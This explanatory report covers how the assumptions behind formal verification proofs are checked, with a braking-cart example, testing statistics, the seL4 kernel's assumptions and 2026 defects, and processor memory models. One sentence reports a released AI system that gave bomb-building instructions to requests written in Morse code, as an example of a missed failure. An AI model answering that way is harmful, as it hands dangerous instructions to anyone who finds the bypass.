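# How the assumptions behind AI safety proofs are checked against the real world

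## What a safety proof assumes and how an assumption can be tested

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a chip or a control system behaves as its designers specified. Engineers have applied it to cars, trains, aircraft and surgical robots, and some researchers hope to apply it to advanced artificial intelligence. Every such proof is about a mathematical description of the system. It applies to the real system only if certain assumptions about the hardware, the surroundings and the specification are true. The proof cannot establish those assumptions, so engineers check them separately, by testing, by monitoring the system while it runs, or by asking experts to look for what is wrong or missing. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, describes formal verification as a "100%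 guarantee given specified assumptions". It also reports that present methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems behave.

### A cart and a wall

A cart rolls at v metres per second towards a wall d metres away. Its brakes take b metres per second off its speed every second, so under full braking it stops in v/b seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so it averages v/2 and covers v²/(2b) metres. The cart therefore never runs into the wall if v²/(2b) ≤ d, or v² ≤ 2bd. With b = 2 and d = 4, v² can be at most 16, so the cart can travel at up to 4 m/s.

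If the floor is wet, braking drops to b = 1, and the cart needs 16/2 = 8 metres to stop from 4 m/s. It has only 4 metres, so it hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s even though the proof contains no error.

Real verification work uses the same arithmetic. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, use it to introduce a theorem prover for systems in which software controls physical motion. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, apply it to a train at position x that must stop before a point e, with the condition x + v²/2B ≤ e, where B is the braking rate. Their train has a controller that never waits longer than T seconds before it makes a fresh decision, and it may accelerate at rate A only if it could do so for the whole of T and still stop in time:

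x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

In this formula, with B = 2, A = 1 and T = 0.5, a cart moving at 2.5 m/s four metres from the wall needs about 3.6 metres to accelerate and then brake, so the controller may accelerate. If other software delays the next decision until a full second has passed, the same manoeuvre takes about 6.1 metres. The proof therefore depends on the controller's timing as well as on the brakes.

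The proof assumes that the brakes deliver b = 2. An assumption is a statement that a proof relies on without proving, and it must hold in the real world for the result to apply. A guarantee is the proof's conclusion. An abstract guarantee holds of the model, here the equations of motion, and an operational guarantee holds of the deployed system, here the actual cart on the floor. The specification is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do, in this case "never pass the wall". A specification is adequate if it captures what people meant and needed. A cart that brakes hard and throws its load against the wall meets this specification, but may still not do what its owner needed.

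The proof also needs an environment model, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects. For the cart, the model describes a floor and a wall. Researchers call it a world model when it is meant to cover the effects of a general AI system, which could include effects on people and institutions. In *KeYmaera X*, Fulton (2017) reminded students who were learning a later version of the prover that the tool gives strong evidence of safety but they have to provide the model.

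A safety proof also depends on a trusted computing base, which is the hardware, software and proof tools that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. This includes the processor that runs the cart's controller and the program that checked the proof. That program must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, publish a list of their assumptions at this level, but not every project does.

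Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification in the model, from validation, which checks the model and the specification against reality. Song and colleagues summarize verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?", though they also count evidence weaker than proof as verification.

### The step from the model to the world

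Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote the relation between the two guarantees in one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The model is m, in which b = 2. The material that engineers gathered before deployment is x, which includes the log of brake trials from which they took the figure of 2 and, for a machine-learning component, the training data. The real system is w, and e is the set of conditions it operates in, today a wet floor. These four are grouped as u = (w, e, m, x) because an assumption is about how the model and its data relate to the real system and its surroundings. A is the assumption, Ĝ the abstract guarantee and G the operational one. If the model satisfies Ĝ and A is true of u, then the real system satisfies G.

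A false assumption removes the reason for trusting a safety guarantee, but it does not make an accident certain. A cart that approaches at 2 m/s on the wet floor still stops safely after two metres, although b = 2 is false. Li and colleagues call an assumption a "necessary condition" for a guarantee. This has to mean necessary for the argument, since the outcome can be good even when the assumption is false.

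They also require that an assumption be satisfiable and that it be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not meet this standard. Their example of a proper assumption is the absence of distribution shift, which means that the data a system receives in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to build and calibrate it. Statistical tests can reveal a difference between the two.

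In practice A stands for many statements joined by "and", such as "the brakes deliver 2 m/s²", "the distance sensor is accurate" and "nobody pushes the cart". If the engineer leaves out a statement that matters, the implication as written is false, and nothing in the proof shows that the statement is missing.

### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues studied the assumptions researchers make about cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery. They took 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 43 dealt with verification, 36 with control and 25 with assurance during operation. They marked every passage that stated a guarantee, a condition for it, or what happens if the condition fails, looking for words such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, which they had developed on a first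 batch of papers and later frozen, and sorted the tags into four categories. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Since one assumption could carry several tags, the figures below are shares of the 637 tagged instances. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the cart.

| Category in the survey by Li and colleagues | Share | What it would include for the cart |
|---|---|---|
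| Modelling | 53.8% | Constant deceleration is a good enough description of braking |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Nobody pushes the cart |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes deliver 2 m/s²; the controller acts on time |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The distance reading is accurate |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of tagged guarantees. Li and colleagues found that perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees, even though a vehicle that fails to detect an obstacle cannot avoid it. They single out one control method as a good example because its safety proof specifies how many measurements may be missing within any stretch of a given length.

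Assumptions about neural networks were rarer still. The survey tagged assumptions about a network's regularity and its architecture separately, and each tag accounted for less than 6% of instances. When authors did state an assumption about the network, it was usually a property fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change when the input changes. Most papers treated the network like any other mathematical function. Li and colleagues point out that when a guarantee of this kind fails, it is unclear whether the network was responsible.

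These figures cover only what papers report, so deployed systems may look better. An engineer may have tested a sensor thoroughly but left the test out of the paper for lack of space. Li and colleagues selected papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favours modelling assumptions. They also excluded research on security, scheduling and human-machine interaction, which partly explains the low counts for timing and human behaviour. They coded the papers by hand, with a second coding of 10–20% of the material, and they acknowledge that their broadest modelling tag may have absorbed assumptions that belonged under sensing or neural networks. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The general finding is harder to dismiss, because a reader checking a guarantee has only the assumptions stated in the paper.

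### Testing, monitoring and expert review

An engineer can test b = 2 directly by braking on many floors and measuring the result. A single measurement of b = 1 refutes the assumption for that kind of floor. Successful trials on dry concrete, however many there are, don't show that the assumption holds on wet tiles. For assumptions about software, testers often use fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to make it fail. They also use differential testing, which means running two versions of the same function on the same inputs and looking for disagreements. A disagreement proves that at least one version is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because both versions may contain the same mistake.

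*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment that tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two such versions would fail together about once in two million inputs. Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than independence predicts, and they rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Some researchers disputed the experiment, though others obtained the same result.

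A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system during operation and reports when an assumption appears to be false. Its advantage over a test is that it checks the assumption under the system's current operating conditions. However, it can only use what the sensors measure, and its warning may come too late. A monitor on the cart would detect the weak brakes as soon as the cart braked, but a warning at 4 m/s and four metres from the wall would be useless. For the warning to help, the cart would have had to try its brakes ten metres from the wall.

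Feng and colleagues build this kind of caution into the proof. In one of their models the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands and θ and φ are unknown. The train measures its actual acceleration, computes bounds on both unknowns, and relies only on the braking that those bounds support. On the wet floor θ is one half, so a controller that allowed for this would limit the cart to about 2.8 m/s when it is four metres from the wall. The engineer no longer has to assume a value for b, but she does have to assume that θ and φ stay constant and that the measurement errors follow a bell curve of known width. A floor with both dry and wet patches would violate the first assumption. For tracks whose slope varies, Feng and colleagues use a second model and assume a limit on how quickly the effect of the slope changes from place to place.

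Expert review can address questions that neither tests nor monitors can settle, above all whether the list of assumptions is complete and whether the specification is adequate. For example, a proof can miss a side channel, which is a route by which information leaks through physical effects, such as timing, that the model leaves out. A password checker may take slightly longer when more of the letters are right, and a proof in a model without a clock cannot rule that out. Fu, Guo and colleagues, in *Modeling and Integrating Physical Environment Assumptions in Medical Cyber-Physical System Design*, trace several recalls of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration to implicit assumptions about the physical environment. Esteves-Veríssimo, in *Assumptions in computer science*, blames designers' habit of regarding the work as done once they have shown an algorithm correct under its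 assumptions. Review can correct that habit, but it relies on judgement, and experts can miss the same thing for the same reason.

### How much failure-free testing proves

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, always the same, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse can ask for so many trials that such a system would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

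(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a hundred takes about 300 trials without a failure. Ruling out one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years. The 5% is the chance that a system with failure rate p passes the test, not the probability that this particular system is that bad.

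Butler and Finelli got figures of similar magnitude with a slightly different method. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see a single failure if software met a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The wait was over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and repairing bugs during testing helped little. They fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as testers removed one bug after another. By that trend, the last bug to be removed before each program met the target would alone have taken tens or hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

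The obstacle is less absolute than the title of their paper suggests, because testing time depends on how often a system must act, and one that acts rarely may be quick to test. They calculate that if a system receives one input a day in use and can be tested ten times a second, testing could reach the same target in 1.3 years. They set such cases aside because flight controls and similar systems act many times a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and that doing so matters for reducing risk, though he doubts that it will be practical everywhere. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers the scientifically justifiable levels of reliability "relatively modest".

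All of this holds only if the tests resemble real use. If the cart makes a million runs on dry floors without a collision, its failure rate by the 3/p rule is below three in a million. But if one in a thousand runs in real use is on a wet floor at full speed, and the cart collides every time this happens, the true rate is one in a thousand, and more dry runs will not reveal it. Song and colleagues give the example of a released AI system that gave instructions for building bombs whenever users asked in Morse code, which nobody had discovered before the release. They conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour.

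A proof does make testing easier in one respect, because an engineer can concentrate on the brakes and the few other things the proof assumes instead of trying every combination of speed and distance. Each measurement of b also shows how large the margin is, which a pass-or-fail result would not. The 3/p rule still applies to rare conditions that nobody has measured.

### How doubts add up

For any two events, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen. It is therefore never more than the sum. Extended to k assumptions, this is the union bound:

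P(at least one assumption is false) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₖ is false)

If the proof is correct and the list of assumptions is complete, the operational guarantee can fail only when an assumption is false, so the chance that it fails is at most the sum of the assumptions' chances of being false. For twenty assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%. It is about 18% if the assumptions are independent, and 1% if they are always either all true or all false. The engineer does not need to know how the assumptions are related, because the bound holds in every case.

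This matters because independence is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong. Each version fails once in a million executions and runs 3,600 times an hour. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If independence can't be assumed, the only safe figure is the sum of the versions' chances of failing, which is about one in 100, a million times higher. Testing could not establish the lower figure. By their reckoning, a year of testing without a failure shows only that joint failures occur less often than about once in 9,000 hours. At the 95% level of the 3/p rule, the figure is once in 3,000 hours.

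Because the failure rates add up, very strong claims are hard to confirm by testing. If twenty assumptions share equally a total allowance of one failure in a billion hours, each may fail no more than once in 20 billion hours. Confirming just one of them by failure-free testing would take 60 billion hours. The sum also includes only the assumptions that somebody listed. Those behind the medical recalls that Fu and colleagues describe were implicit, so nobody could have estimated how often they would fail.

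## The seL4 kernel and its published list of assumptions

The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs with full control of the hardware. It decides which program may use which memory and when each program runs, so a fault in it can crash or expose everything else on the machine. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines, completed the first machine-checked proof that such a kernel's code is correct. They also listed seven assumptions behind the proof, which appear in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. Two further assumptions, about logic and proof software, are not on that list. Seventeen years of releases and defect reports give some idea of how well these assumptions have held.

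Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by a member of the project. seL4 is small because its developers left out everything that can run outside the kernel. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, which seL4 keeps isolated from one another. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program, only if it holds a capability, a token that records what the holder may do with that object. The carmaker NIO has sold electric cars that run seL4 since 2024, and the kernel also protects autonomous aircraft and national-security systems.

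### What the proofs establish

The central proof concerns functional correctness. A formal specification describes what each kernel operation should do, and the proof shows that the C code behaves as specified "and nothing more", in the words of the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. It took the developers 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Further proofs link the C code to the machine code that the processor runs:

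B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification)

Here B(X) is the set of all behaviours X can show, and ⊆ means "is contained in". If no behaviour in the specification's set lets a program change data without permission, then no behaviour of the machine code does either, and nobody has to read the C code to know this.

Functional correctness does not show that the specification is good, so the developers also proved that the specification has three security properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorization. Availability means that it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources. Confidentiality means that it cannot learn another program's information without authorization. Proving confidentiality involves comparing pairs of runs, so it requires a closer match between the specification and the code than containment, but the result still carries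 over to the code as the other two do.

These security proofs apply only to a system that is set up correctly. Integrity fails if the designer gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between the security domains of one particular scheduler, not between every pair of programs on the machine. To reduce mistakes, the developers wrote a language in which a designer states which components may access what. In some configurations, software with its own proof then sets up the system to match that description at startup.

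Each proof covers only certain configurations, which are combinations of a processor architecture and a set of build options. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, filled two gaps in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. It proved confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, which already had proofs of functional correctness and integrity. It also proved functional correctness on the RISC-V architecture for the MCS version of the kernel, which can cap the processor time of less important tasks so that a critical one meets its deadlines. Proofcraft is now adapting the MCS proof to AArch64.

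| Configuration | What the proofs cover in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | C code and machine code |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | C code, with integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | C code and machine code; for MCS, functional correctness |
| Intel x86-64 | Some configurations, but none that use Intel's VT-x virtualization |
| Several processor cores | Nothing yet; work is in progress |

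### How the compiler came off the list

A proof about C code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. Heiser thinks that GCC, the compiler the project uses, probably has bugs, since it contains hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so the compiled code could behave differently from what the proof assumes.

The developers check GCC's output rather than trying to prove GCC itself correct. After GCC compiles the kernel, an automatic tool proves that the machine code has the meaning that the functional-correctness proof gave to the C code. GCC can have bugs, as long as none of them affected this kernel.

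The developers replaced one large assumption with some smaller ones. The tool relies on a formal description of the processor's instructions and on the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation itself says do not offer the same assurance as Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for the rest of the chain. The trade still seems worthwhile, because a faulty kernel now gets through only if the compiler makes a mistake and the tool misses it.

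Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V as the architectures with this check. RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture to have it, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. AArch64 is not listed, so its users still have to trust the compiler, as does anyone who builds the kernel with the wrong compiler settings. Compilers do make mistakes in translation. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) includes a fix for an error that GCC 14.2 made on RISC-V when translating seL4_Yield, the call a program uses to give up its turn on the processor.

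### The rest of the list

The proof does not cover all of the kernel's own code. The Arm version contains about 340 lines of assembly language, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and accessing hardware directly, and the proof assumes that these lines are correct. If this code failed to save a register, a program could resume with a value that belonged to another program.

The boot code, about 1,200 lines, is also outside the proof. The proof shows that if the kernel's data are consistent before an operation, they are consistent after it, so the boot code has to set up a consistent state at the start. If it gave two programs the same block of private memory, they would not be isolated even if every later operation were correct. The developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to a detailed executable specification. For the current version, they rely on people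 reading the code carefully, as they do for the assembly code.

Under hardware management, the list covers the cache, which holds copies of recently used data, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recently used address translations. Both make memory access faster, but the kernel sometimes has to clear or update them. The proof assumes that the kernel does this correctly and that doing so does not affect its own behaviour. An outdated TLB entry could let a program reach memory that the kernel had already given to another program. The developers test these operations heavily and run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. The tests also cover some verified operations, to check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

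Virtual memory is a more subtle case. It gives each program its own map from the addresses it uses to places in physical memory, and the proof fully covers how the kernel uses these maps to keep programs apart. But the kernel also reads and writes memory through a map, so a bad change to that map could disturb the kernel itself. The developers assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they justify this by proving that the kernel meets a set of conditions. The seL4 Foundation writes, "You have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions." Isabelle/HOL checks that the kernel meets each condition the developers chose, but it cannot detect that one is missing.

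The next assumption on the list is that devices using direct memory access (DMA) are absent or do not misbehave. DMA lets a device such as a network card write to memory without involving the processor. A card with the wrong address could overwrite the kernel, and a proof about the processor's instructions cannot prevent that. Whoever builds the system has to make the assumption true. One way is to verify the driver, the program that tells the device where to write. Another is to use an IOMMU, a hardware component that limits the addresses a device can reach. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, uses an IOMMU when it reuses Linux drivers, so its users have to trust the IOMMU and its settings instead. On some architectures, even a driver without DMA can halt the whole system by writing to a read-only hardware register.

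The broadest assumption is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering. Researchers test such models against real chips, but these tests don't show whether a particular chip has a fault. The Rowhammer attack is a well-known violation of the assumption. The usual formal model assumes that a memory cell changes only when it is written to, but a program can flip bits in rows it never writes to by accessing neighbouring rows very many times. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP* that a successful Rowhammer attack would not refute a security proof, just as the wet floor did not refute the proof about the cart.

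A hardware assumption can also become impossible to check because the evidence for it is no longer available. The seL4 developers used the time each instruction needs on an older Arm processor to calculate upper limits on how long the kernel's operations take. Arm then stopped publishing those times, and the analysis went out of date. Heiser and his colleagues have since redone it for RISC-V processors with open designs.

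The two assumptions outside the list are that the axioms of higher-order logic do not contradict each other and that Isabelle/HOL checked this proof correctly. If the axioms were contradictory, much of mathematics would fail along with the seL4 proof. An error in Isabelle/HOL is easier to imagine, since unsound proof tools exist. Its designers kept the code that every proof depends on as small as they could, and a separate small program can recheck a finished proof. The seL4 Foundation advises people worried about the proof to focus on the seven listed assumptions, which are much more likely to cause problems.

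### An assumption known to be false

The last of the seven assumptions, which applies only to the confidentiality proof, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. "We know this not to be the case," the seL4 Foundation adds. The proof covers the places inside the kernel where one program could leave a value for another to find, but it does not cover timing channels.

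The form of the theorem explains why. Write s ~ t if an attacker cannot tell state s from state t. Take two runs that begin in such a pair of states and differ only in a secret. The theorem is that after any number of steps the attacker still cannot tell the two apart:

s ~ t ⇒ s′ ~ t′

where s′ and t′ are the states that the two runs have reached. Everything depends on what counts as part of a state. The model has no clock, so the states would still match if an operation took longer whenever a secret bit was 1, as with the password checker. Leaks through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them, can escape a model in the same way.

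In the notation of Li and colleagues, A is false, so the operational guarantee G does not follow. The developers can claim only a weaker guarantee, that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. This is still useful, because an attacker cannot read a secret that the kernel failed to erase and must rely on timing or other physical effects. But most people would take "confidentiality" to mean more than this. A company that runs two customers' programs on one processor would need a separate defence against timing leaks, and Heiser reports that research on extending the proofs to cover these leaks is still in progress.

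### Defects in the code outside the proofs

According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in testing or use since 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code within the verified configurations, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and the compiler.

The project itself reports this count, which is zero partly by definition, since a failure counts only if verified code departs from its specification. The count is still evidence about the trusted computing base. If Isabelle/HOL had accepted a false step that mattered, or if the developers had misunderstood the C language, someone would probably have found a departure by now. In work that the Foundation cites, outside researchers got a similar result for CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. They spent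 about six CPU-years testing it with randomly generated programs. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong translations.

In release 16.0.0, of 22 July 2026, the developers concentrated on validating assumptions and fixed two security defects that affected verified configurations. The more serious one could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. A program could place a block of memory in its address map, then remove the part of the map that contained the block while keeping its outdated capability for the block. If the program then requested cache maintenance on the block, the kernel did not check whether the block was still in the map. The processor reported a fault while the kernel was running, and the whole system crashed.

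The seL4 Foundation rates the defect as critical, and it was present in every earlier version. The proof could not reveal it because the proof assumes that cache maintenance does not affect the kernel, so leaving out a check before that operation makes no difference in the model. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification rules out kernel exceptions and crashes. He had included the usual condition that the proof's assumptions hold, but that condition was not met on 32-bit Arm.

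The other defect involved PAR_EL1, a processor register, in configurations where seL4 hosts virtual machines on Arm. When the kernel switches from one virtual machine to another, it has to save such registers and restore them later, but it did not do this properly for PAR_EL1. With the right timing, code in one machine could overwrite a value that code in another had written and was about to read back. The seL4 Foundation rates this as medium and describes it as a limited compromise of integrity. Switching between programs is another operation that the proof assumes to be correct.

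In the same release, the developers fixed a more serious flaw that has no bearing on the list. On Intel processors with VT-x virtualization, a malicious guest system and the program that manages it could together make the kernel jump to an address they had chosen and run their own code with full privileges. No proof covered that configuration. In the previous two major releases with security fixes of this kind, the flaws were also outside the proofs' coverage. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) included a fix for a crash in unverified configurations with several cores, and its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) included one for a crash with VT-x that dated back to version 4.0.0.

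Work on the MCS proofs uncovered some of the defects that the developers fixed in 2026, so extending a proof is one way to test what earlier proofs left out, though it doesn't find every defect quickly. The 2024 release had already addressed a different crash in cache maintenance, on AArch64 configurations without a proof. Both crashes contradict the belief that cache maintenance is harmless, yet the one on 32-bit Arm remained for another two years.

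Release 17.0.0 followed later in 2026. This time the developers worked on unverified configurations and audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic, the AI company, for reporting a number of the issues. Its announcement does not explain how Anthropic found them or break them down by assumption, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, the boot code had more issues than the assembly code. In its general programme for disclosing vulnerabilities, Anthropic uses its AI models to look for possible bugs, which people then assess. If models can do much of this work, auditing a short list of unproved code could become easy enough to repeat for every release.

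Attacks on complete systems test many assumptions at once, including any that nobody listed. In its HACMS programme, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had red teams look for weaknesses in seL4-based vehicles by trying to break into them. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, it invited participants to "steal this drone", and according to Heiser nobody compromised the seL4-based system. That is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on the attackers' skill, the time they had and the parts of the system they could reach. The contest did not reveal the cache defect on 32-bit Arm, which already existed in 2021. A contest can easily miss that defect because an attacker who controls only a program without the necessary capabilities cannot trigger it.

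### Focused scrutiny and brittle evidence

Gerwin Klein, one of the leaders of the verification work, argued in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so anyone attacking or defending the kernel can concentrate on the rest. The seL4 Foundation similarly argues that its list of assumptions gives people a few specific things to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code. The Foundation counts about 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code, compared with roughly 10,000 lines that the proof covers.

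Murray and van Oorschot accept that proofs focus scrutiny in this way, but they call proof "an especially brittle form of assurance". A proof of this kind no longer guarantees its conclusion when an assumption is slightly wrong. An engineer who learns that a cart's brakes are 5% weaker than she assumed can allow about 5% more room to stop. There is no similar calculation for a kernel in which one operation occasionally causes a fault.

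They also argue that proofs have side effects, because developers may change a program to make it easier to prove and users must restrict how they deploy it to keep the assumptions true. An seL4 user who wants everything the proofs offer has to run the kernel on a single core, verify or confine every driver that uses DMA, and choose a configuration that the proofs cover. The seL4 Foundation's *Releases* promises working proofs only for released versions. Until release 16.0.0, the default value of one option for 32-bit Arm processors hosting virtual machines differed from the value in the verified build, so a user who kept the defaults got a kernel that the proof did not cover.

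Murray and van Oorschot also complain that few people read the conditions. They compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people tend to discover after a disaster. In February 2018 they counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own FAQ explained why the proofs don't guarantee this. Even specialists find the proofs hard to interpret. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it in two lectures.

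Testing is not a better basis for trust, because it also rests on assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot observe that fuzzing assumes the program in use will never enter a state that it did not enter during the tests. That is almost certainly false for any program of realistic size, and testers seldom write it down. The two defects of 2026 also support Klein's view, since both were in operations that the developers had explicitly assumed to be correct. Reviewers could see from the list that cache maintenance needed checking, but no one checked it closely enough, and the defect stayed in the kernel through every release before 16.0.0.

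Once the cache assumption turned out to be false, the proof no longer assured users of 32-bit Arm against crashes, but most of them still had some protection. The developers worked out separately which users were exposed. A program can trigger the crash only if it has capabilities that Microkit and CAmkES, the project's two frameworks for building systems, do not give to their components. Users who had built directly on the kernel had to check whether any untrusted program held "Untyped" capabilities, which give it raw memory in which it can create new objects, including threads able to cause the crash.

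## Processor models and computer arithmetic tested on real chips

The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves according to a formal model, which is a mathematical description of what each machine instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. Other proofs about software need a similar assumption. Manufacturers rarely publish their chip designs, so outside researchers test a model by running small programs on real chips and comparing the results with what the model allows. They have found errors in both the models and the chips, as well as effects that the models leave out, such as information leaking through the cache and sums that depend on the order of addition.

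### Turning a manual into a model

Manufacturers used to describe their processors in English and in informal code that no computer could run. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at the chip designer Arm to turn such documents into an executable specification. The documents for two families of processors came to more than 6,000 pages, with over 50,000 lines of informal code.

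Correcting the grammar of this code changed about 12% of the lines, though few of the errors would have confused a human reader. More seriously, no code described the basic cycle in which a processor fetches an instruction, executes it and moves on to the next. The details were scattered through the English text, and the team needed some time to work out cases such as a memory fault during the fetch.

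Once the specification could run, the team compared it with Arm's test suites, its simulators and the designs of five processors then in development. They simulated billions of instructions. For the processor designs they also used bounded model checking, which searches all behaviours up to a fixed number of steps for a mismatch. They found bugs in everything they compared, including the specification.

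Reid wanted many points of comparison because a single mistake was unlikely to appear in all of them. But the points all came from one company, so they could still share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. *Who guards the guards?* (2017) describes a further check at Arm, where engineers wrote a second, higher-level specification that processor designers could review without expertise in formal verification. The engineers then used automatic tools to verify the two specifications against each other.

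A correct specification can still be the wrong one for a particular chip. Some instructions that have a definite meaning on Arm's larger processors are "unpredictable" on its microcontrollers, which may respond to them by doing almost anything the program's privilege level permits. A proof based on the specification for the larger processors would therefore not be reliable for a microcontroller.

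Researchers outside Arm often write processor models in Sail, a language designed for this purpose. Tools can turn one Sail model into both an emulator for testing and definitions for proof assistants such as Isabelle, as *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) explains. Engineers can therefore test the same description that a proof relies on, although they have to trust that the tools translate it correctly. Sail models of mainstream processors are complete enough to boot operating systems, and researchers have run one version of the Arm model against Arm's own validation suite. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) reports that RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, has adopted the Sail model as an official reference.

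These models are much stronger on ordinary instructions than on the operations that an operating system uses to manage the hardware. *Arm systems semantics* describes the behaviour of address translation, cache maintenance for instruction fetching, and exceptions as "mostly obscure". The cache maintenance behind seL4's 2026 crash is one of these operations.

### A litmus test, step by step

Reid's specification leaves out memory ordering, which concerns when one processor core sees what another has written. Researchers test models of memory ordering with litmus tests, which are tiny programs with two or more threads. A model predicts the possible outcomes of each program. In a classic litmus test called store buffering, two memory locations, x and y, start at 0, and r1 and r2 are private registers.

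| Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|
| write 1 to x | write 1 to y |
| read y into r1 | read x into r2 |

Suppose the machine carries out one instruction at a time and keeps each thread's instructions in order. There are then six ways to interleave the four instructions. If thread 0 finishes before thread 1 starts, r1 is 0 and r2 is 1. If thread 1 finishes before thread 0 starts, r1 is 1 and r2 is 0. In the other four cases, both writes come before both reads, so both registers end up as 1.

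No interleaving leaves both registers at 0. For r1 to be 0, thread 0 must read y before thread 1 writes it. For r2 to be 0, thread 1 must read x before thread 0 writes it. Each thread also writes before it reads, which gives a circle:

write x → read y → write y → read x → write x

The write to x would have to come before itself.

Real multicore processors can nevertheless leave both registers at 0. Each core puts its write in a queue, called the store buffer, and carries on without waiting for the write to reach memory. Both threads can therefore read 0 while both 1s are still in the buffers.

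*Herding cats* (Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig, 2013) describes models that handle this by specifying which arrows a processor guarantees. A model forbids an outcome only if the guaranteed arrows form a circle. On x86 processors, the type in most PCs, a write followed by a read of a different location may take effect in the opposite order. The first and third arrows are therefore not guaranteed, so there is no circle and the x86 model allows both registers to be 0. A programmer can restore the two arrows by putting a fence between the write and the read in each thread. A fence is an instruction that makes the core finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones.

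This matters if x and y are flags that control access to something the threads share. Suppose each thread raises its own flag and goes ahead only if the other's flag is still down. A proof that assumes simple interleaving shows that the threads never both go ahead, but on an x86 chip without the fences, they sometimes do. The seL4 proofs avoid the problem by covering only one core.

### Thousands of tests on Power and Arm chips

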